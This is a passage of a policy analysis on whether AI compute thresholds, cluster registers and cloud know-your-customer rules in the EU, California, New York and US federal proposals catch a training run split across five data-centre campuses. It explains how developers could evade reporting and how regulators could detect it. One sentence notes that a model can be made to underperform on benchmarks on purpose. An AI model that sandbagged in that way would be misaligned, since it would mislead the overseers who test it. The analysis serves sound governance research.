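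*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, would treat generating general-purpose synthetic data as a separate activity from training. It points out that a developer can store the data and use it for several models, and that the computation behind each useful example depends on how many samples the developer rejects. These are real accounting problems, but leaving this work out would exempt one of the parts of training that is easiest to move elsewhere.

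The European Commission's guidelines also cover models made by merging or averaging other models' weights, and the compute used to produce all the combined weights counts towards the new model's total. In low-communication training, the campuses' copies of the model differ between synchronisations, so a developer might claim to be training five models of 9.2×10^25 FLOP each. Under the guidelines, the total for the combined model would still include all five.

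Providers can leave out other computation, such as safety tests, failed experiments and the training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. When they use distillation to train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, they can also leave out the compute that went into the larger model. These exclusions apply wherever the work takes place.

Whether later training counts toward a model's compute total depends more on who does it than on where. Training by the provider or on its behalf adds to the original model's total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an independent company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the five-campus model, that threshold would be about 1.5×10^26 FLOP.

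### Adding up the five campuses

The European Commission lets providers calculate the total from their hardware with the formula already used for the example, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. If the chips differ, the provider uses a weighted average of their speeds. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. For example, if a sixth campus like the others joined for 30 days, it would add about 3.1×10^25 FLOP and bring the total to 4.9×10^26.

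The provider can also estimate the total from the model's size and training data, counting about six operations per parameter per token if the model uses all its parameters for each token. By this method, a trillion-parameter model trained on 77 trillion tokens takes about 4.6×10^26 FLOP, regardless of the number of training sites. Either method is acceptable if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30%.

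| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Who counts | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| When duties begin | Notice within two weeks of knowing the total will pass the threshold | Start of a run meant to pass the threshold | Start of a run meant to pass the threshold |
| Duty to report the total | Yes | No | Not unless the state office asks |
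| Geographic condition | Model offered in the EU | None in the definition | Some development, deployment or operation in New York |
| One campus (9.2×10^25) | Above | Below | Below |
| All five (4.6×10^26) | Above | Above | Above |
| Day the five campuses pass the threshold | 2 | 20 | 20 |

No campus alone reaches 10^26 operations in 90 days, but the run as a whole passes that threshold on day 20. An honest developer can easily tell, because coordinating the campuses to train one model requires it to know how many chips are working and for how long. Its duties are the same as if all 150,000 chips were in one hall.

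Splitting a training run across sites may make the law slightly stricter relative to the model's capability. If low-communication training on five sites takes 1.4 times as much compute, a developer would reach the threshold of 10^26 operations with a model about as capable as one trained with 7×10^25 operations at a single site.

How compute is measured matters more for a single campus, which would pass 10^26 operations on its own at 44% utilisation but not at 40%. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could have a larger effect, because it doubles an H100's peak speed. The European Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations but prescribes no method for estimating the total.

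### Checking a declared total

Someone outside the company has a harder task. Erben and colleagues treat a developer that reports too little compute as a separate problem from one that reports nothing.

For declared runs, they propose that regulators request both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and compare them. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, so they suggest treating only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This test is too coarse to detect a missing site. If the hardware estimate left out one of the five campuses, it would be only 20% too low. If it covered only one campus, it would be too low by a factor of five, still under the tenfold limit.

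A list of sites would make the comparison more useful. Erben and colleagues recommend that the notice describe the clusters used in each phase of training, and suggest it could include networking details for "geo-distributed training". The developer would send the notice when it commits resources to the final pretraining run, usually a few days to a few weeks before training starts. An inspector could then compare each site's chips and running time with the declared total, and check whether the links between sites could support the described training method.

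Electricity use gives a third estimate. Five campuses drawing a combined 240 megawatts for 90 days would use about 520 gigawatt-hours, but the records of any one campus would show only about 104. The regulator needs all five sets of records and a way to tell training from other work, since a campus that serves users can draw just as much power. Comparing the estimates can expose inconsistent figures, but not false figures that agree with one another. Erben and colleagues conclude that direct verification would require a regulator or trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

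Cloud companies already track how many chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing and maintenance, so their records don't depend on the developer's own account. Those figures put an upper limit on the compute used in the customer's training run, and more detailed measurements of activity could narrow it. If one cloud company hosted all five campuses, it could add up the usage. If several companies hosted them, each would see only its own part, and Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could evade oversight by dividing a run between them. If the developer owns the campuses, there is no separate company to consult.

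Even with complete records from every site's owner, an inspector might not be able to tell whether a training run had crossed a compute threshold, because five jobs of equal length could be training one model or five. The inspector would need evidence that the sites had exchanged updates, and the clearest evidence would be in the developer's own training logs.

National borders add a legal problem. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The European Commission can demand documents from a provider that sells in the EU, but to make a foreign cloud company open its records, it would have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from that company's government. For five campuses in three countries, the Commission might need three such arrangements. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative, in which developers ask their cloud companies for usage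 data to prove their compliance. Honest developers could use this data to show that their totals are right, but the scheme wouldn't stop a dishonest developer from declining to take part.

### Finding undeclared runs

If a developer declares nothing, the regulator has no compute total to check. Erben and colleagues consider identity checks on large cloud customers and a register of big clusters. Both depend on what is visible at a particular company or site. Two of their other suggestions work equally well regardless of how many sites a developer uses.

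One way to check a developer's declared training compute is to infer it from the model's performance. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors and score higher on benchmarks, so a regulator could investigate any model that seems too good for its declared total. However, better training methods weaken this inference. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that people often overestimate the compute needed to train the company's models. A regulator inferring compute from performance might have suspected Anthropic of under-reporting when the company had only become more efficient.

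The other approach is to protect employees who report violations. An engineer who keeps five campuses synchronised knows they are training one model, even if nobody outside the company does. Erben and colleagues would protect employees of cloud companies as well as those of developers. SB 53's new protections cover only a developer's employees who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still apply.

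Erben and colleagues also discuss chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read. Such logs could cover both declared and undeclared runs, but the technology wasn't available when they wrote, and it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers and cloud companies around the world.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the threshold every year and consider whether it is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", which gives the state a way to improve its definition. Requiring developers to report total compute with a breakdown by site would make the threshold somewhat easier to verify.

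### Ball's case against compute thresholds

In late 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training across several data centres could undermine compute thresholds altogether. Ball wrote that there could be many ways to "slice up 10^26 floating-point operations", and expected the technique to improve because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers all had reasons to work on it. A developer could then make it harder for governments to see the full scale of its computing.

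Ball gave the example of a rule requiring data centres to verify the identity of customers whose computing exceeds a threshold. A developer could divide its run so that no single facility supplied enough computing to trigger the check. Ball didn't expect the leading American companies to do this, but worried that someone else might. Ball also acknowledged several technical unknowns, such as whether one run could use different kinds of hardware. Google has since answered part of that question by combining two generations of its chips in one run.

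The example works because each facility compares only its own share of the computing with the threshold. The EU, California and New York apply their thresholds to the model's total, which stays the same when the work is divided among sites. Ball's argument is therefore convincing against rules that a data centre applies only to the computing done on its own site, but it doesn't show that multi-site training removes a developer's duties under the laws now in force.

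It does show why those duties are harder to enforce. A developer willing to break the law could leave a single-site run unreported too, but a very large cluster attracts attention, so the developer is less likely to be caught if it spreads the run over several sites. This matters less for a well-known company with public products and thousands of employees than for the unknown developer that worried Ball.

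Ball's other objections apply wherever training takes place. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies. If legislators raise it to spare the smaller ones, they also exempt more capable models, because the same amount of compute now produces a better model. Ball noted that, within 18 months of GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Reasoning models add another difficulty because they can improve their answers by using more compute after training.

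### Capable models below 10^26

These objections look stronger after Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026. According to 机器之心, McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that this does not rule out a higher total for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

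An efficient training run can stay below the threshold even if every chip is in one building, so adding up compute across sites would not bring it over the limit. SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and its developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report safety incidents involving that model.

The EU's lower threshold still covers any model offered there that was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 so that the Commission could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That change would now remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the Claude models released in 2026. The Commission could still classify them by their capabilities, but it would have to justify each classification. Erben and colleagues also proposed reviewing the threshold frequently,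 and considered tying it to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

Limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, would avoid the geographic problem and some of the difficulty with efficiency. Loss doesn't depend on where the chips are, and it falls when a developer finds a better method, even if total compute stays the same. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits of this kind. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which all three laws count.

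Regulators could also use benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues see the advantage of measuring capabilities directly, but a regulator can't run the tests until the model exists, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. A compute estimate is available before training begins, so it is worth keeping as an early warning even if it no longer identifies every capable model.

### Bills before the US Congress

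Congress was considering three major frontier AI bills in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so developers could still have to calculate their training-compute totals for California and New York.

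The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. An earlier, July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act varied its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Neither the release of a model nor the size of its developer depends on the number of training sites.

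Under the bills, splitting a run across sites would therefore change the developer's legal duties only if the definition of an advanced model referred to the amount of hardware at one location. If the definition used total operations, a five-campus run would count in full, as it does in California, and regulators would have the same difficulty verifying the total. Regulators could apply a capability-based definition by testing the finished model, without knowing where the developer had trained it.

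## Rules for registering computing clusters

A training-compute threshold relies on developers to count their own operations. Under a cluster register, anyone who holds a large set of AI chips reports where it is and how fast it can run, whether or not anyone is training a model on it. This gives the regulator a list of places where a frontier run could happen, without waiting for a developer to declare one.

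The usefulness of such a list depends on how the rule defines a cluster. Each of the five campuses in the example may be too small to report if they count separately, but together they exceed every limit that governments or researchers have proposed. The United States has produced two definitions, one in a 2023 executive order and one in a proposed 2024 regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has written a much stricter definition for a draft treaty.

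### Reasons to register hardware

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, explained its interest in hardware when it proposed the regulation in the Federal Register (2024). BIS wanted to know how many American companies were developing the most capable models, planned to develop them, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Officials wanted the information partly to judge whether they should encourage companies to build particular kinds of model, and partly to prepare for adversaries who might misuse them.

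A register lets the regulator calculate an upper limit on the amount of computation an owner could have used for training. At full speed for 90 days, the five campuses could perform about 1.2×10^27 operations. If their owner declared only one model, trained with 10^25 operations, the regulator could ask what the chips had done for the rest of the time. A register can also give the regulator early notice, because companies plan clusters well in advance. BIS proposed that companies report any large cluster they intended to acquire in the next six months.

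The drawback is that owners have to report hardware that never trains a frontier model. Most AI compute goes to inference, so many registered clusters would only serve users.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The Commerce Department could set the technical conditions. Until it did, a cluster had to meet three conditions at once:

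- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively". This means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

About 101,000 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic and would draw roughly 160 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to complete 10^26 operations, which was the order's threshold for reporting a model. The hardware rule therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

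Each campus in the example has a peak speed of 3×10^19 FLOP/s, less than a third of the limit. Together they reach 1.5×10^20, but the limit applied to a "single datacenter", so the developer would have had no cluster to report. It would still have had to report the model under the order's separate rule for training runs. One campus could also pass 10^26 operations in 98 days without being large enough to register, so splitting isn't the only cause of this gap.

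The result also depends on how "theoretical maximum" is read. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, which brings a campus to 6×10^19 operations per second. Nvidia's higher figure, which counts skipped multiplications by zero, doubles this to 1.2×10^20 and would put every campus over the limit. But the order referred to capacity "for training AI", so an owner could reasonably have objected to that figure.

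The order repeated the single-site condition in its instructions for reporting foreign cloud customers, under which a model counted by default only if it took more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster that met the same three conditions. A foreign developer's five-campus run would have fallen outside this provision despite using 4.6×10^26 operations. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, pointed out this weakness while the order was still in force, and noted that California's SB 1047, which never became law, used the same figures for speed and networking without requiring a single data centre.

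### The Commerce proposal of 2024

In September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting rule that no longer required the machines to be in one place. Machines would belong to one cluster if "data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through one another, and their combined theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations per second. BIS also added the words "without sparsity", which exclude Nvidia's doubled performance figure. With that wording, a single campus would fall below the limit in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, which had been uncertain before.

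Dropping the co-location requirement allowed several sites to count as one cluster, but raising the minimum link speed excluded some clusters that the order had covered, such as one whose machines communicate at 200 Gbit/s.

For ordinary synchronous training, the five campuses need links of at least 2.6 Tbit/s, almost nine times the proposed limit of 300 Gbit/s. If those links counted, the developer would have had to report one cluster of 1.5×10^20 FLOP/s. It is unclear whether they would count, because the definition refers to "data center networking". A developer could argue that this means the network inside a data centre, not hundreds of kilometres of fibre between campuses. BIS used the broader term "networking" when it explained the definition to the public, but only the narrower wording would have entered the regulations. BIS also didn't specify whether the limit applied to a single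 connection or to the total between two sites.

This dispute wouldn't arise with low-communication training. Campuses that synchronise every 100 steps need 6 to 26 Gbit/s, depending on the precision of the values they send. If the developer installed links of only that speed, each campus would count separately and none would be large enough to report.

The reporting would have been fairly light. Companies above a threshold would have notified BIS every quarter and answered its questions within 30 days. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that the rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The duty would have applied to American companies' foreign branches as well as to anyone in the United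 States, so a campus in another country might still have counted.

BIS listed topics that its questions had to cover, including training plans, the security of model weights and the results of safety tests. The list didn't include which clusters worked together. BIS was free to ask about other matters, and a question about shared training runs would have been an easy way to address the problem, but only for companies that already had something to report.

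### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s, which have about 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s and 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. The speed threshold is about 6,300 times lower than the American one.

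The draft treaty's purpose explains much of the difference. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. According to If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues for such a treaty, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Together they cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own that many. The drafters considered lower limits, such as eight H100s, but small clusters are harder to find.

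Scher and colleagues count chips as part of the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Each added alternative brings in more clusters, whereas added conditions in the American definitions left fewer clusters to report because all of them had to be met.

The five-campus developer would have to register under this definition whether or not the campuses counted as one cluster, because each has almost 1,900 times the permitted speed. The register would list the location, type and number of chips and the connections between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days and promise not to divide up chips to take a cluster below the limit. The Commerce proposal had no such clause, and a ban on deliberate evasion might not cover a developer that chose five campuses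 because electricity was easier to get that way.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce proposal | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | 10^20 operations per second | Above 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | Above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB |
| Number of H100s at the limit (16-bit) | 101,000 | 101,000 | 16 |
| Machines in one place | Required | Not required | Enough to join them |
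| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s required | Over 300 Gbit/s required | Over 25 Gbit/s is enough to join them |
| Shared workload | Not considered | Not considered | Enough to join them |
| One campus | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Five campuses as one cluster, fast links | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Five campuses as one cluster, slow links | No | No | Yes |
| What decides the result | "single datacenter" | "data center networking" | The limit of 16 |

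### Ways to join sites into one cluster

The easiest way to define a cluster is by physical location. An inspector can see which chips are on a site, and the owner can report them without knowing what its customers are doing. But this definition fails when a developer spreads a training run over several sites. The boundary of a site is also open to dispute. If each building of Meta's Prometheus counted as a separate data centre, some might be too small to require reporting.

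A test based on link speed can count distant sites as one cluster, and an inspector can check it from network equipment and fibre contracts. It works for synchronous training over dedicated fibre, but much less well for low-communication training. Lowering the speed threshold would help, but would also group unrelated sites. A transitive definition, which also groups sites connected only through other sites, could turn all the AI data centres on Microsoft's dedicated network into one cluster, even if each was working on a separate job. With a threshold of 25 Gbit/s, a literal reading might even group the data centres of unrelated companies that both have fast internet connections.

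None of the three texts combines clusters on the basis of common ownership. A rule that did so would cover a developer that owned all five campuses, however they were linked. Legislators could borrow from SB 53, which already counts affiliates' revenue as part of a company's own. Large cloud companies would always exceed the limit and would have to report all their sites, including those that only serve users. This seems tolerable because these companies are few and well resourced. The larger gap concerns rented hardware. If five companies each owned a campus and rented it to the same developer, the campuses would still count as five separate clusters.

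The test closest to the regulator's real concern is whether the sites are working on the same model. Scher and colleagues include this test, which would cover rented campuses and sites joined by slow links. But a cloud company may not know that its customer is also using chips elsewhere, so only the developer could report reliably. The set of sites working on a model can also change quickly. In Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo, groups of chips joined a run partway through, and a 90-day run could begin and end between two updates of MIRI's register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) notes that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable", and enforcing this test would be even harder than reporting, because nothing about the hardware at one site proves that it is part of a larger run.

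A regulator could avoid some of these difficulties by registering smaller sites and adding up their capacity itself. If Executive Order 14110 had set its limit at 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, each of the five campuses would have had three times the limit, even with the words "single datacenter" unchanged. The owner would then report each site's main users and external links, and the regulator could ask a developer that appeared in several entries whether it was using those sites for one model. This would mean more paperwork and more entries about hardware that isn't training anything, and it would still leave out any site below the new limit.

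### Clusters below the registration limit

How much this matters depends on what unregistered clusters could do together. Rahman (2026) modelled this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that a well-funded developer could combine clusters below registration limits for training runs above current legal thresholds, but at a sharply rising cost.

This finding is based on much smaller experiments. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to tests with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model, then extrapolated by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of SB 53's threshold. Rahman considers the general conclusion robust but sees substantial uncertainty in the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. Rahman also assumes that the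 developer has enough fresh training data and is willing to train for up to two years, and acknowledges that both assumptions favour the developer.

Rahman also thinks a company would have little reason to pay the extra cost unless regulation became a serious obstacle. But a developer that chose the five-campus layout for power-supply reasons could fall outside a register without intending to.

### A memory limit

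Rahman proposes fixing the definition of a cluster by limiting memory as well as speed. During training, a chip's memory must hold parameters, gradients and optimiser state. In low-communication training, each site normally keeps a whole copy of the model, so the site's memory limits the model's size, while its speed affects only how long training takes. Some chips have far more memory than others of the same speed, so two sites with equal numbers of H100-equivalents can hold models of very different sizes.

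An earlier version of MIRI's definition, which appears in *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, set a limit only on speed. In April 2026, MIRI announced that it had added a memory limit of 1,280 GB, equal to the memory of 16 H100s. A cluster now has to be registered if it exceeds either limit.

Rahman estimates that the change cuts the largest model that a single unregistered site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer that stayed below the limit would have to either train a smaller model than its total compute justified or split the model between sites, which would also reduce quality. To get an equally good model, it would need about five times as many sites. MIRI wrote in April that the cost would nearly double, while Rahman's paper in May put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

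Neither increase would stop a rich and determined developer, and Rahman doesn't claim otherwise. The number of sites probably matters more than the money, because each site needs equipment, premises and technicians. That gives auditors more purchases to notice and employees more opportunities to report what is going on. Rahman therefore recommends combining the memory limit with whistleblower programmes, inspections and a registry of individual chips.

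The limit would affect few people outside AI development. Research workstations with four to eight graphics processors fall well below it, as do rendering farms, which use a different kind of memory. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB, half the permitted amount. But newer chips have more memory. Nvidia's GB200 system has 192 GB per chip, so seven chips would exceed the memory limit and eight would also exceed the speed limit. A small laboratory that replaced an old server with a new one could have to register it. The treaty's technical body could raise the limits, but each increase would also allow unregistered sites to do more.

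A memory limit makes no difference for sites as large as the five campuses. If each used 80 GB H100s, it would have 2.4 million GB of memory, far above MIRI's limit, but MIRI's speed limit already covers it. Adding a memory limit set in the same proportion to the American definitions wouldn't help either, since that limit would be about 8 million GB, the memory of 101,000 H100s. Bringing the campuses onto an American register would require a lower size limit or a better rule for joining sites.

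### Duties in force in December 2026

No government appears to require companies to register AI clusters by their computing power. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and its entry in the AGORA policy database, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists it as "now defunct". The Commerce Department's proposal to carry out the order never became a final rule. AGORA's entry for the proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), recorded it as unfinished two months before the revocation. No state has adopted MIRI's draft treaty.

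The training-compute laws in the EU, California and New York apply to models and their developers, not to clusters themselves. In November, BIS (2026) announced its newest rule on computing hardware, describing controls on remote access to American chips in third countries, but did not mention a cluster register. Three frontier AI bills before Congress could lead to new reporting duties, but none is law.

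Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes another bill, which would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. A single site with all the chips in the five-campus example would draw 240 megawatts and clearly have to report. Each of the five campuses draws about 48 megawatts on average but would probably have a connection of 50 to 60, so whether it had to report could depend on whether the law measured average use or capacity.

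## Identity checks on cloud customers

Developers often train models on clusters owned by other companies. Cloud companies that rent out chips, a business known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), know who their customers are. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would require them to verify that information, keep it on file and, in some versions, report very large jobs to the government. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024 but does not appear to have finished it. Even under a finished rule, if the developer in the five-campus example rented each campus from a different company, every company could comply fully without learning how large the run was.

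### What a provider can observe

Cloud companies record each customer's name, billing address and payment details, the chip-hours they bill for, and the internet addresses the customer connects from. To keep a cluster running, they also measure its power use, the traffic between its machines and the volume of data entering and leaving. Seferis and Fist (2026) say in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that some providers also track how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally see the customer's code, training data or model.

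In the example, renting one campus for 90 days would appear on a bill as 65 million chip-hours. That is 2.3×10^26 FLOP if every chip runs at peak speed throughout, but 9.2×10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A provider that has only the bill therefore can't tell whether its customer passed 10^26 FLOP.

Providers find it harder to tell what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using only data on power, traffic and chip activity has recognised AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. That result comes from cooperative conditions, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers. Research on uncooperative customers is recent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Tajdari (2026) tested such software against five rounds of attempted evasion. The software used only readings that reveal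 nothing about a model's weights or data.

### Duties under a KYC rule

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes customer checks based on the rules for banks. A provider would identify the customer, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it), and check these details against government registries. It would ask what the customer wanted the chips for and watch for use that didn't match. It would also report customers who fit a high-risk profile set by the government, and the government could order the provider to cut them off.

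These duties would apply only to customers who used more than a set number of operations, initially about as many as it took to train GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or far above this limit. Because a customer's total grows over time, they suggested warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the limit.

A split run produces the close cases that were expected to be rare. With a limit of 10^26 operations, the provider of one campus in the example would get its first warning on day 49 and its second on day 78, and that campus's share of the run would end just short of the limit. The five campuses together would have passed the limit on day 20. The warnings would still give each of the five providers a reason to ask questions, but the first would come about a month after the run had passed the limit.

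US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Compliance is also expensive. US financial institutions spent about $41 billion on measures against financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller burden on cloud companies, because only a handful of their customers would be large enough to matter.

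### The US proposal of January 2024

The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined two presidential orders with different aims. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

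The rule would cover any US person or company selling IaaS, including American resellers. These sellers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, unless the department exempted them for good security practices. They would also have to make sure foreign resellers of their services did the same, and to pass on those resellers' reports about AI training. The rule would not cover American customers or foreign companies renting out their own chips.

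A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model, as quoted in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI and US IaaS*. A later change to an existing arrangement could also trigger a report. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives the Commerce Department's example of a reportable transaction, in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's infrastructure. The report would include the customer's identity and information about the training run, according to JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules*.

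The duty would depend on what the provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding the question. But a provider that did not suspect its customer was renting four other campuses would not have known about the full training run.

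The words "could result" might have closed part of this gap. The provider of one campus knows that its customer could perform up to 2.3×10^26 operations there, so it might have had to report the deal even if the customer performed fewer than 10^26. This would have depended on what counted as a large model, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Commerce Secretary was to set the technical parameters later. If the Secretary had kept the default conditions in Biden's order, which required a single data centre, the five-campus run would not have met them.

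The rule was partly aimed at hackers, so it covered many companies that could not host a frontier run. The members of i2Coalition, which submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), include web hosts and domain registries, and most are small or medium-sized. In an earlier consultation, some companies had warned that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds, and others that skilled hackers would get past the checks anyway. Egan and Heim had suggested a light check for every customer and a thorough one, which is the one that matters for AI oversight, for those above the compute threshold.

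### Status in the United States and elsewhere

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not yet enacted.

The part about AI training also lost its basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency behind his own 2021 order for another year. The department could therefore probably still finish the identity checks, but it would need a new basis for requiring reports on training runs. Separately, export controls can restrict remote access to American chips.

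*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the UK and the US have all relied on compute figures that developers report, with no independent technical check. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that provide models, not on the cloud providers they rent from. The UK tests models by agreement with developers.

### One run on five clouds

The table compares the records of a company hosting all five campuses with those of a company hosting only one. The rental bill uses $1.95 per chip-hour, the price that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates for Anthropic's computing in 2024.

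| | Provider of all five campuses | Provider of one campus |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents rented | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Chip-hours in 90 days | 324 million | 65 million |
| Operations at 40% utilisation | 4.6×10^26 | 9.2×10^25 |
| Rental bill | $630 million | $130 million |
| Day the customer passes 10^26 | 20 | Never |
| Traffic between campuses | Recorded at both ends | Recorded at one end |

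A company hosting all five campuses can match the traffic leaving one with the traffic arriving at another, and add up the operations. A company hosting only one sees a large customer that regularly exchanges data with outside addresses. It may suspect a larger training run, but it cannot measure the rest of it and is not required to report the suspicion to anyone.

The developer may have split the run because no single company had enough chips available, or it may have done so to stay below a reporting limit, which is called compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 a day and some customers began dividing their deposits to avoid being reported. Dividing deposits for this reason is now a crime in the US, even if the money is legitimate.

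Compute structuring can be sequential, with one job continuing where another stopped, or parallel, with several jobs training one model together. Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes the parallel form much more feasible than before, and that work on KYC schemes and monitoring is too slow to keep up. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

### Adding up the records

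Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to find customers buying from several of them at once. Seferis and Fist worked out how the sums might be done, assuming that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training:

1. Each provider compares a job's total operations, speed and internal bandwidth with low limits, and keeps a record of any job that exceeds one of them. The suggested limit on total operations is 10^24, a hundredth of the legal threshold, so that small pieces of a large run still count.
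2. Providers send these records to one another or to a central body, using a customer identifier in place of a name.
3. The recipient adds together a customer's jobs that follow one another, and those that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. If the combined operations or speed exceed a further limit, an inspector investigates.

In the example, the five records would add up to 4.6×10^26 FLOP, putting the run over the threshold. The speed limit would flag the customer even sooner. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone staying below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1.1×10^18 FLOP/s, and one campus sustains 11 times as much. Its provider would therefore notice the customer without help from competitors, but the limit would also flag much smaller customers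 doing nothing unusual. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs.

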